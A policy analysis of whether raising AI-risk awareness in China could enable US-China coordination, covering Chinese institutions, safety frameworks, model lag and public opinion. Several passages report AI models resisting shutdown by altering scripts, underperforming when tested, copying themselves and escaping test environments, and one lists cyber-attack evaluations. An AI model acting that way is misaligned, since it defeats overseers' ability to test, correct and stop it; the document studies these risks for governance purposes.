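# Raising awareness of AI risk in China as a route to international coordination

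## The argument and the people it has to reach

The United States and China build the world's most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. Some researchers think that later versions could kill people on a mass scale or permanently escape human control. They fear a race above all, because a company or government that expects its rival to skimp on safety has a reason to skimp too. One proposed remedy is to raise awareness of the danger in China. If Chinese leaders, officials and citizens took it more seriously, Beijing would have its own reason to accept limits, and the two governments could agree on safeguards that neither would adopt alone.

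Such an agreement could be as modest as two governments warning each other of accidents, or as ambitious as limiting what their companies may build. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping settled on a channel for AI safety in September. That is a modest step, and people who want to raise awareness in China usually hope for more, namely restraint that requires each side to give something up.

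### Five premises

In full, the argument needs the following claims:

1. Concern in China about catastrophic AI risk is still too weak to change policy.
2. Communication can raise it.
3. Greater concern would change what China's government is prepared to accept.
4. Washington and Beijing can reach an agreement despite their rivalry.
5. Each can check the other's conduct well enough for the agreement to hold.

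All five have to be true. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, provided the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The argument can fail in different ways. If Chinese leaders already worry a great deal about AI risk, a campaign to worry them adds little, but an agreement is closer than the argument assumes. If neither government can check the other, even a thoroughly alarmed Politburo would hesitate to slow Chinese companies, since it could not know whether American ones had slowed.

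It also matters what "concern" means. An official can know about a risk and believe in it, yet still rank it below economic growth or the supply of chips. Another may rank it high but refuse to give up anything to reduce it. Communication can plausibly spread knowledge and belief, but changing what China would accept requires a willingness to make sacrifices.

The people who favour this route disagree about where China stands now. An opinion article in Sixth Tone, *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024), comes closest to the listed premises, with its view that awareness of AI risk was rising in China but the field needed more funding. Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, were more optimistic. They told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that China is more invested in reducing AI risk than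 many people realise, and that this makes coordination more feasible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, makes a similar case in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Its staff collected statements by Chinese leaders and scientists and read them as showing a consistent willingness to engage since 2017.

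Neither case supports the claim that Chinese concern is too weak. If Ng, Tse and MIRI are right, Americans are the ones who most need to hear about Chinese concern. MIRI's evidence is also limited, because much of it consists of speeches to international audiences, and a vice premier risks very little by giving a speech at Davos.

Critics mostly dispute the later premises. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more sympathetic. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now because each government will decide by its own national interest. Sheehan still wants talks because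 each side can learn better ways to test models and, without talks, will assume the worst about the other.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a more mundane obstacle: neither government has an office that both understands frontier models and has the authority to act on what it finds. Others doubt that China is the right place to start. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could regulate its own companies and keep its lead, without necessarily needing an agreement. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI argues that a fear of losing to China, fed by selective evidence, keeps Americans from accepting any slowdown. If so, persuading Beijing would leave a large part of the problem unsolved.

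### Misuse, accident and loss of control

"Catastrophic risk" covers three kinds of event, and a government can worry about one while ignoring the others.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Cyberattacks are the best-tested case. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government bodies that test AI models, gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a simulated corporate network to attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a real target would be harder. Catastrophic misuse would be an attack on a power grid, or a terrorist group getting a model's help with a new pathogen.

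In an accident, the system errs without anyone intending harm. A military warning system might mistake sunlight on clouds for missiles, and commanders with minutes to decide might believe the warning. Joe Biden and Xi addressed this danger in 2024 when they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding covering all military decisions in which AI plays a part.

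Loss of control, or *shikong* (失控) in Chinese documents, means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. For example, a model might behave well whenever it detects a test, and copy itself elsewhere when its operators try to switch it off. According to MIRI, Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved unpredictably. Neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow.

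These differences affect what the two governments can discuss. Terrorists with a powerful model threaten both, and Semafor quoted Bessent as saying that the purpose of the talks was to keep models away from "nonstate actors". The Asia Society analysts also expect discussions to begin with cyber and biological misuse. They include loss of control only in their most optimistic scenario, even though the current version of China's official AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, explicitly addresses it.

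### Who decides in China

Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party. Under him, the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee set the party's direction. The State Council, the cabinet led by Premier Li Qiang, runs the ministries. Party commissions supervise the ministries in the fields leaders care about most, and several of these commissions cover AI.

The Asia Society analysts mapped the people involved as of mid-2026. Cai Qi, who ranks fifth in the Standing Committee and is Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commissions for national security and for cyberspace. Ding Xuexiang, who ranks just below him, oversees economic planning and helps coordinate the big state programmes in AI and semiconductors. Two vice premiers from the wider Politburo also matter. He Lifeng handles trade negotiations with the United States, and Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, including computing infrastructure.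 Many bodies below them share the work.

| Body | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registers generative AI services and requires security assessments; controls online content, algorithms and data |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation strategy; sometimes represents China at AI safety meetings |
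| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, investment and data centres |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and other trade measures |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomacy on AI |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime and infrastructure protection; intelligence |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses, with its own channel to the top |

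Foreigners who want to talk about AI risk tend to meet diplomats, who have little power over Chinese AI companies and would have to pass any warning on to someone who can act on it. The foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the industry ministry or the cyberspace regulator. The commerce ministry has real tools, but the planning commission can intervene in sensitive cases.

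The cyberspace administration may offer the fastest route, since its threat assessments go up through Cai Qi. But the agency became involved in AI through its censorship work, and its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. According to *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, online information and network security rank among the top concerns in China, and technical standards there aim partly to keep chatbots from giving politically undesirable answers. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so it covers these concerns as readily as the risk of losing control of an AI system. Raising concern about *anquan* in general could therefore lead to more censorship without more caution about frontier models.

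The officials have advisers, some of whom are academicians, members of China's national academies of science and engineering. The title carries weight with the party. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and the foreign ministry relies on his institute for ideas. Zeng Yi runs a safety institute in Beijing under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yao and Xue also backed the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. None of these advisers has authority to negotiate. A few academicians do hold office. Huang Ru, a microelectronics specialist, is a vice chair of the planning commission and reportedly manages an AI organisation there, but the commission concentrates on industrial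 policy and data centres, not the safety of frontier models.

### Their counterparts in Washington

In the United States, expertise and authority are divided between offices in much the same way. Bessent leads the dialogue because it grew out of the trade negotiations he runs, but the Treasury has few staff for the job and little experience with AI. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The office that knows most about such tests is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It works with the leading companies under voluntary arrangements and cannot stop them from releasing anything.

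The State Department, under Marco Rubio, houses the arms-control specialists. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, both want a say over frontier models, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024. Commerce, under Howard Lutnick, also writes the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Bessent's and Rubio's departments helped draft the latest curbs. A Chinese official who hears Bessent propose cooperation on safety is therefore hearing it from a man whose department has just helped tighten the chip rules.

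Diplomats classify meetings between the two countries by who attends. **Track 1** talks are between officials only, such as the meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and the US-China AI Dialogue that the governments agreed on in 2026. **Track 1.5** talks mix officials with private experts. In **Track 2** talks, private experts meet without officials, as at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Yao and Western scientists signed joint statements on red lines for AI. Scientists at a Track 2 meeting may understand the risks very well, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. The Geneva talks had official authority but lacked technical expertise. The Asia Society analysts blame their collapse after the change of American president mainly on the choice of generalist diplomats and White House aides to staff them, without the backing of an institution that had technical capacity and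 authority over frontier models.

### How far Chinese models trail

What each government would give up in a deal depends partly on who is ahead and by how much. Published estimates of the American lead range from a gap of less than 3 percent to a lag of more than a year, mostly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score. It found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a low of four months and a high of 14. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the level of the best Chinese model. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had scored 146.8, so the Chinese model was at least seven and a half months behind. The same gap can also be described as a difference in scores, with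 DeepSeek-V3.2 only about 6 percent below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in Epoch's table, which runs to December 2025.

Headlines about a vanishing American lead in AI tend to use percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Caixin Global (2026) gives 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gives about 3 percent. These numbers depend heavily on the test, because when most models answer nearly every question, their scores are close together however much they differ on harder work. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that by late November a different index, from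 the firm Artificial Analysis, scored the best American model at 65 and the best Chinese one at 47, a gap of 28 percent, though the firm had recently changed its method.

Government testers find a lag close to Epoch's. Across nine benchmarks in five fields, CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The gap is wide on cyber skills alone. On the simulated network, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, although Bloomberg's journalists wrote in the article El Financiero carried that it practically equalled Anthropic's most advanced model.

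Epoch AI also calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months. This figure compares release methods, not countries. Tom's Hardware confuses the two comparisons when it warns that China's lag could grow to nine months, because it starts from an estimate for open-weight models. The best-supported range for China's lag in publicly released models is six to eight months.

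The true lead may be longer, because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for a while. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this, though that is the writer's personal estimate. The same article puts the gap at 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models, for instance by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That figure rests largely on work by the think tank IFP, whose researchers estimate that the top American companies have 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones.

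Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Qian quotes, thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. By his reasoning, Washington could pause alone for some months but would need Chinese restraint for anything longer. ChinaTalk disputes this calculation, arguing that if American companies release new models later, Chinese companies have less to copy and slow down too. Beijing's incentives are different, because a freeze for both countries at today's levels would keep China in second place, while a ceiling somewhat above the American frontier would give its companies time to catch up. Chinese officials could therefore reject the freeze and accept the ceiling without any change in how much they fear AI.

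Because the lag is short, each country also has a stake in the other's safety practices. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* advises readers to expect whatever worries them in American AI to appear in China about six months later. People in Washington often draw a more competitive lesson from the same lag. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable, nobody had a clear answer.

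## What Chinese leaders and officials already say and do about AI risk

China's leaders could be "aware" of AI risk in four senses. They could know of it, believe in it, give it priority over other goals, or give something up to reduce it, such as a few months of progress or an export. The claim that their concern is too weak to change policy may be true in one sense but false in another.

A government document that describes a danger shows that its drafters knew of it. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether officials believe the danger is real, but what officials write for each other is better evidence than what they tell foreigners, because a warning at an international summit also makes China look responsible. Officials show how much priority they give safety when it competes with other goals for staff, money or a place on the legislative calendar. Only cases where someone actually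 gave something up for safety show a willingness to make sacrifices for it.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security against attack, and official texts on AI seldom make clear which their drafters mean. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years, called for 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The party's own English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", but "establish a regulatory system for AI security" would be just as correct. Readers of the official version may think of models that escape their operators' control, while the alternative suggests hackers and spies.

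Chinese leaders have also long used variants of the phrase 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*) about AI. It can be translated as "safe and controllable", which describes a system that does no harm and obeys its operators, or as "secure and controllable", which suggests equipment that no foreign supplier can tamper with or cut off. According to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), the context suggests that for years leaders meant national security and sovereign control. Official translations are also inconsistent. In *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a summary of a speech by Xi from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, AI should be "secure and controllable" in one paragraph and "safe, secure and controllable" in another.

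Two officials who spoke in September 2026 meant very different things by AI risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, of the cyberspace regulator, urged vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems by themselves. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was worried about what Americans might do with AI. He called for stronger AI security because American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

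*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, puts both worries under the heading "inherent safety risks of AI". The risks listed there include models that hide their abilities from testers and, two pages later, "certain countries" that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. A Chinese official who is very worried about AI *anquan* may therefore be worried about access to foreign chips.

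More specific terms help only a little. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writing has no established definition of *shikong*, or loss of control, for AI. It distinguishes between a machine that no longer follows its rules or its operators' wishes and people who can no longer manage the machine, so a faulty delivery robot could count as loss of control. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, found that Chinese writers use "existential risk" (*shengcun fengxian*) mostly when they translate or summarise foreign research. TC260 comes close to the idea in the 2026 framework, though, where it asks for prompt action on risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展).

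### What the party's leaders have committed themselves to

On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the National Security Commission, the party body that monitors threats to the state and to party rule. The meeting called for protecting political security and improving the *anquan* (safety or security) governance of network data and AI. The official summary did not name a specific AI danger, a responsible agency or a deadline.

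The Third Plenum's decision went further by committing the party to building a system of oversight, but it did not specify which dangers the system would cover. Sheehan sees a clue in the clause's placement, since it appears in a passage on public safety that also deals with disaster relief, food and drugs, and biosafety. The party's leaders addressed AI-generated content in a separate section, so he is confident that they meant something other than censorship here. Later commentaries were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an opinion piece in the party newspaper People's Daily called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models.

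In February 2025, AI was added to the National Emergency Response Plan's list of areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risk. The listing is weak evidence for that, since the list also includes network data security. TC260's emergency guide for generative AI services, finalised in September 2025, sorts incidents into ten categories taken from an existing cybersecurity standard. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, among many other concerns. The guide prepares officials better for a hacked chatbot than for a model that copies itself across the internet, but the national plan does list AI as a possible source of emergencies.

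Xi addressed AI risk in April 2025 at a Politburo study session, where the party's top leaders listen to an expert and the general secretary then gives instructions. He asked for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". Such instructions matter because ministries have to show that they are carrying them out. But the session's official headline was about self-reliance and practical applications, which suggests that these rank above risk among his priorities.

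The five-year plan for 2026–2030 also puts development first. The party's recommendations for the plan, adopted in October 2025, include better laws, standards and ethical norms for AI, according to People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, reads the plan as treating AI as a key driver of industrial upgrading, one that needs a supportive legal environment. Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026) describes targets for an efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data. Neither account describes a government commitment to limit what companies may build.

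Xi made his strongest statement on AI risk so far in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he said AI was advancing so fast that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. In January he had used the term about future technologies in general. The foreign ministry's English summary of the July speech omits the phrase but keeps his demand that AI always remain under human control.

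Arcesati doubts that Xi meant by "human control" what Western safety researchers mean by it. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal carried an essay that took the term to include preserving human judgement and power in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group gives more weight to how prominently Xi placed safety in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of their remarks or mention it only out of duty. She writes that it remains to be seen whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

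### Three versions of the safety framework

The fullest official account of AI risk comes from TC260, which works under the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered risks well beyond content and data leaks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* summarises the framework's loss-of-control scenario, in which a future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and eventually competes with humans for control. TC260 wrote that nobody could rule this out.

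In version 2.0, from September 2025, TC260 added that loss of control might start with a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and made preventing it a governance principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the countermeasures, which are to have humans keep the final decision at critical stages and to have "circuit breakers and one-click control" available in extreme situations. A one-click stop does little against a model that has already copied itself to a machine its operators do not control, which is part of the scenario TC260 had described. TC260 also warned that terrorists might learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from AI systems, and proposed keeping such material out of training data.

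Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, describes much of this as already happening. TC260 refers to industry reports of models that altered shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke out of isolation into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface states that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that whether its development will outrun human foresight and control calls for "attention and vigilance". Briefing the drafters on deceptive models now would therefore repeat what they have already written.

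None of the versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that companies should treat the framework as a yardstick regulators can measure them against, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a transcript of the broadcast. Parts of it have also quickly become standards. Within four months, TC260 drafted a list of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0, and ten days after releasing version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

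This domestic use is the best available evidence that Chinese officials believe the document's warnings about loss of control. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was written mainly for a domestic audience, even though it came with an official English translation and appeals for cooperation. The government released it during China's own Cybersecurity Week, a week before the UN General Assembly met, and used the UN meetings to promote a different document, a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei had also helped with version 2.0.

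Version 3.0 gives priority to AI innovation, calling its promotion the "first task" (第一要务). On catastrophic risk, TC260 proposes to "actively study" norms that countries might agree on, which could take years.

### What a model has to pass before release

China has no general AI law. In its work plan for 2026, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. But the plan's list of 14 draft laws to submit to the legislature included no AI law, according to the translation in The National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). In early November, Wang Ruomeng, a planning commission official, was still promising to speed up the legislation. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that he also promised safety standards for the whole life of a model, with transition periods for companies. The delay is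 weak evidence of how concerned officials are, because the cyberspace regulator can issue binding rules without a new law.

The Chinese government issued its most important AI rules in 2023. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, a company that offers the public a model able to influence opinion or mobilise people must register it and pass a security assessment before release. The company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 sets out the tests, which cover 31 kinds of risk under five headings: content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability.

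Chinese regulators already have the kind of pre-release checkpoint that many American safety advocates want. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the current rules chiefly target content and ordinary security harms, although they think regulators could extend the same system to catastrophic risk. A model could in principle pass the assessment without anyone checking whether it would help design a pathogen or resist a shutdown.

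Much of the newer rule-making follows the same pattern. According to Mondaq's *China Issues Draft Rules On Interactive AI Services*, the draft rules on chatbots that imitate human personalities would ban content that harms national honour or ethnic unity and require providers to watch for users in distress. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a state-led safety benchmark announced in July 2026 deals with concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (invented facts).

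The main exception is the policy on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the cyberspace regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry listed "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions. Officials have also started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters would be the world's first. If the final version requires a company to prove that its agent obeys a stop command, China will have a binding rule about loss of control.

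### What developers disclose

Chinese companies publish very little about dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted any concrete safety result for a named model, including tests for toxic language, privacy or cyberattacks, but not general claims that a model was safe. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 releases had a published result, and only nine had one by the day of launch.

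The count probably includes many minor releases that nobody would expect to be dangerous. It also has no American comparison, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models. The firm's more informative finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

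Companies may test more than they publish. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without publishing the results. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments promising to assess models before release. A July 2025 update added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. That month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that should trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone keeps these promises.

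Such tests are already needed. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Where China has accepted costs

China's clearest sacrifices so far concern cyberattacks. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict core technology for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or rank among the world's top ten. Running such a model abroad would count as an export. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson justified the plan by citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control.

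Companies had begun to adapt by November. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, so users can no longer download and modify the full version. Free downloads had helped Chinese models spread around the world, so companies that withhold them give up some of that reach.

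But safety is only one possible motive. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that China has recently used the same export catalogue to gain leverage over other countries, for instance through rare earths. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. Alibaba may also earn more from a model that customers cannot run themselves.

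China has made no comparable sacrifice to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. The export rules would keep powerful models from foreigners but allow Chinese companies to train and use them at home. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters. Chinese advisers have also rejected the slowdown that some American companies now favour.

### Two readings of the same record

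In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared public statements by prominent experts and policymakers in China and the United States. They used the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, to find related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They then selected statements from officials and from academics who advise the government, and did much the same for the United States. In both countries they found concern about runaway self-improvement and about systems that escape human control. The Chinese statements also expressed concern about content that violates socialist values, which had no American equivalent.

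Wasil and Durgin warn that their search was "not meant to be systematic or comprehensive" and that their method was subjective. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so even a senior official who dismissed the danger would not have appeared. Chinese writers also use the term "existential risk" mainly when discussing foreign work, so searching for it tends to find people who already read Western safety research. Of the seven Chinese quotations on safety in the paper, four come from scientists and three from TC260, and two of the TC260 quotations concern forbidden content. Three of the five American quotations come from members of Congress. The comparison shows that the ideas were circulating in China by 2024, but not how common they were among people in power.

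MIRI's collection, which its staff updated in October 2026, usefully includes statements by Xi and other senior leaders, but it is a selection of encouraging ones. The Carnegie researchers examine Chinese policymaking in more depth and are more cautious. Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" in 2024 that China shared concerns about extreme risks, but he also quoted a saying popular among policy advisers, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A year later he and Singer judged that Beijing still gave more weight to opportunity than to risk. They are optimistic mostly about what Chinese policymakers believe about the risks.

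Sceptics think official concern comes from a desire for political stability and control of information. The binding rules are their best evidence, and Sheehan and Singer agree that politically sensitive content has been the main reason for those rules. Lu adds a commercial reason to doubt the warmer language of 2026. Chinese models are now good enough to compete abroad, so China gains by sounding responsible to foreign customers and governments.

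The two readings overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. A party that wants to control everything important in China has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody controls, and to want a reliable way to shut it down, even if it shares no values with safety researchers in California. The motive matters more for the choice of safeguards. A government that cares mostly about stability will fund content filters and monitoring first, and may see little reason to test whether a model behaves differently when it isn't being watched.

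On present evidence, the officials who write China's AI rules know about catastrophic risk and probably believe it is real. Xi knows about it too, though it is unclear what he understands by loss of control. Safety has risen on the leadership's agenda but still ranks below development, and the leadership has mostly made sacrifices for it to guard against cyberattacks and foreign access. The premise that Chinese concern is too weak to change policy is therefore out of date for misuse but still largely right for loss of control. A campaign that only informs senior officials would add little; it would have to persuade them to put preventing loss of control ahead of something else they want.

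Pending decisions on the agent standard and the AI law could show whether the sceptics or the optimists are closer to the truth. If the sceptics are right, the standard will cover monitoring, user records and content checks, and the law will regulate applications but not the most capable models. If the optimists are right, at least one of the two will require tests for dangerous capabilities and set consequences for companies whose models fail. The strongest evidence for the optimists would be regulators holding back a politically harmless Chinese model because it had deceived its testers, even though an American rival was already on sale.

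## What the Chinese public thinks, and whether it affects policy

Senior Chinese officials already know about catastrophic AI risk, so a campaign could try to reach the public instead, hoping that worried citizens would push their leaders to give safety more priority. This would work only if citizens worried about the most powerful AI systems in particular and the party responded by restricting those systems.

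### Optimism in the international polls

People in China are among the most optimistic in the world about AI. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* reports that in Ipsos's 2025 survey data, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents said products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with fewer than 45 percent of Americans. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, the Chinese figure was 78 percent. The details of the 2025 figure are hard to check, because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which published it, notes that Ipsos supplied the Chinese data and may not have included them in its own reports.

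A survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne asked more about risks. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, or about 1,000 per country on average, from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 67 percent of Chinese respondents were concerned about negative outcomes, but only 10 percent believed that the risks outweighed the benefits. While 63 percent said AI needed regulation, 69 percent thought the current safeguards were sufficient.

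That last figure is a problem for a campaign, since most respondents seem to believe someone is already dealing with the risks. The New York Times report *Where are China's AI doomers?* (The Star, 2026) describes parents who let their children use AI toys because they assume the government would not allow a model to produce anything harmful.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports the newest survey on what kind of AI rules people want. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,036 in China, chose between pairs of hypothetical AI policies. Each policy put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied from pair to pair, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

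Across the seven countries, people chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. In China the preference for safety was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents wanted the government in charge rather than companies, and China was the only country where respondents preferred national rules to international ones. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether "AI requires regulation", agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so Chinese citizens apparently do want AI regulated, but under national rules. The policies people chose between concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and they might answer differently about a treaty to prevent a catastrophe.

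### What Chinese surveys find about advanced AI

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has asked the public directly about uncontrolled AI. For its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), it surveyed 2,000 mainland adults online in July and September 2025. Respondents rated how threatening 17 security challenges were to China, including "Uncontrolled General Artificial Intelligence and Super Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Reality", on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table shows some of the ratings.

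| Challenge | Average score | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | 59.7% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling against China | 3.28 | 43.8% |
| AI used in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34.4% |
| Climate change | 3.01 | 32.1% |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI | 2.86 | 29.5% |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 24.6% |
| Terrorism | 2.63 | 23.2% |

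Uncontrolled AI came 13th of the 17, but almost three in ten respondents saw it as a serious threat, and it scored above nuclear war. People were more worried about AI in connection with weapons, and even more about losing access to foreign technology.

The most detailed survey on catastrophic risk is older and much narrower. For the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, two researchers at Peking University surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at their own university in April 2024. They recruited through message boards open only to current students and paid each respondent a few yuan. Graduates of these universities fill many senior posts in China, so these students' opinions may matter more than the average citizen's.

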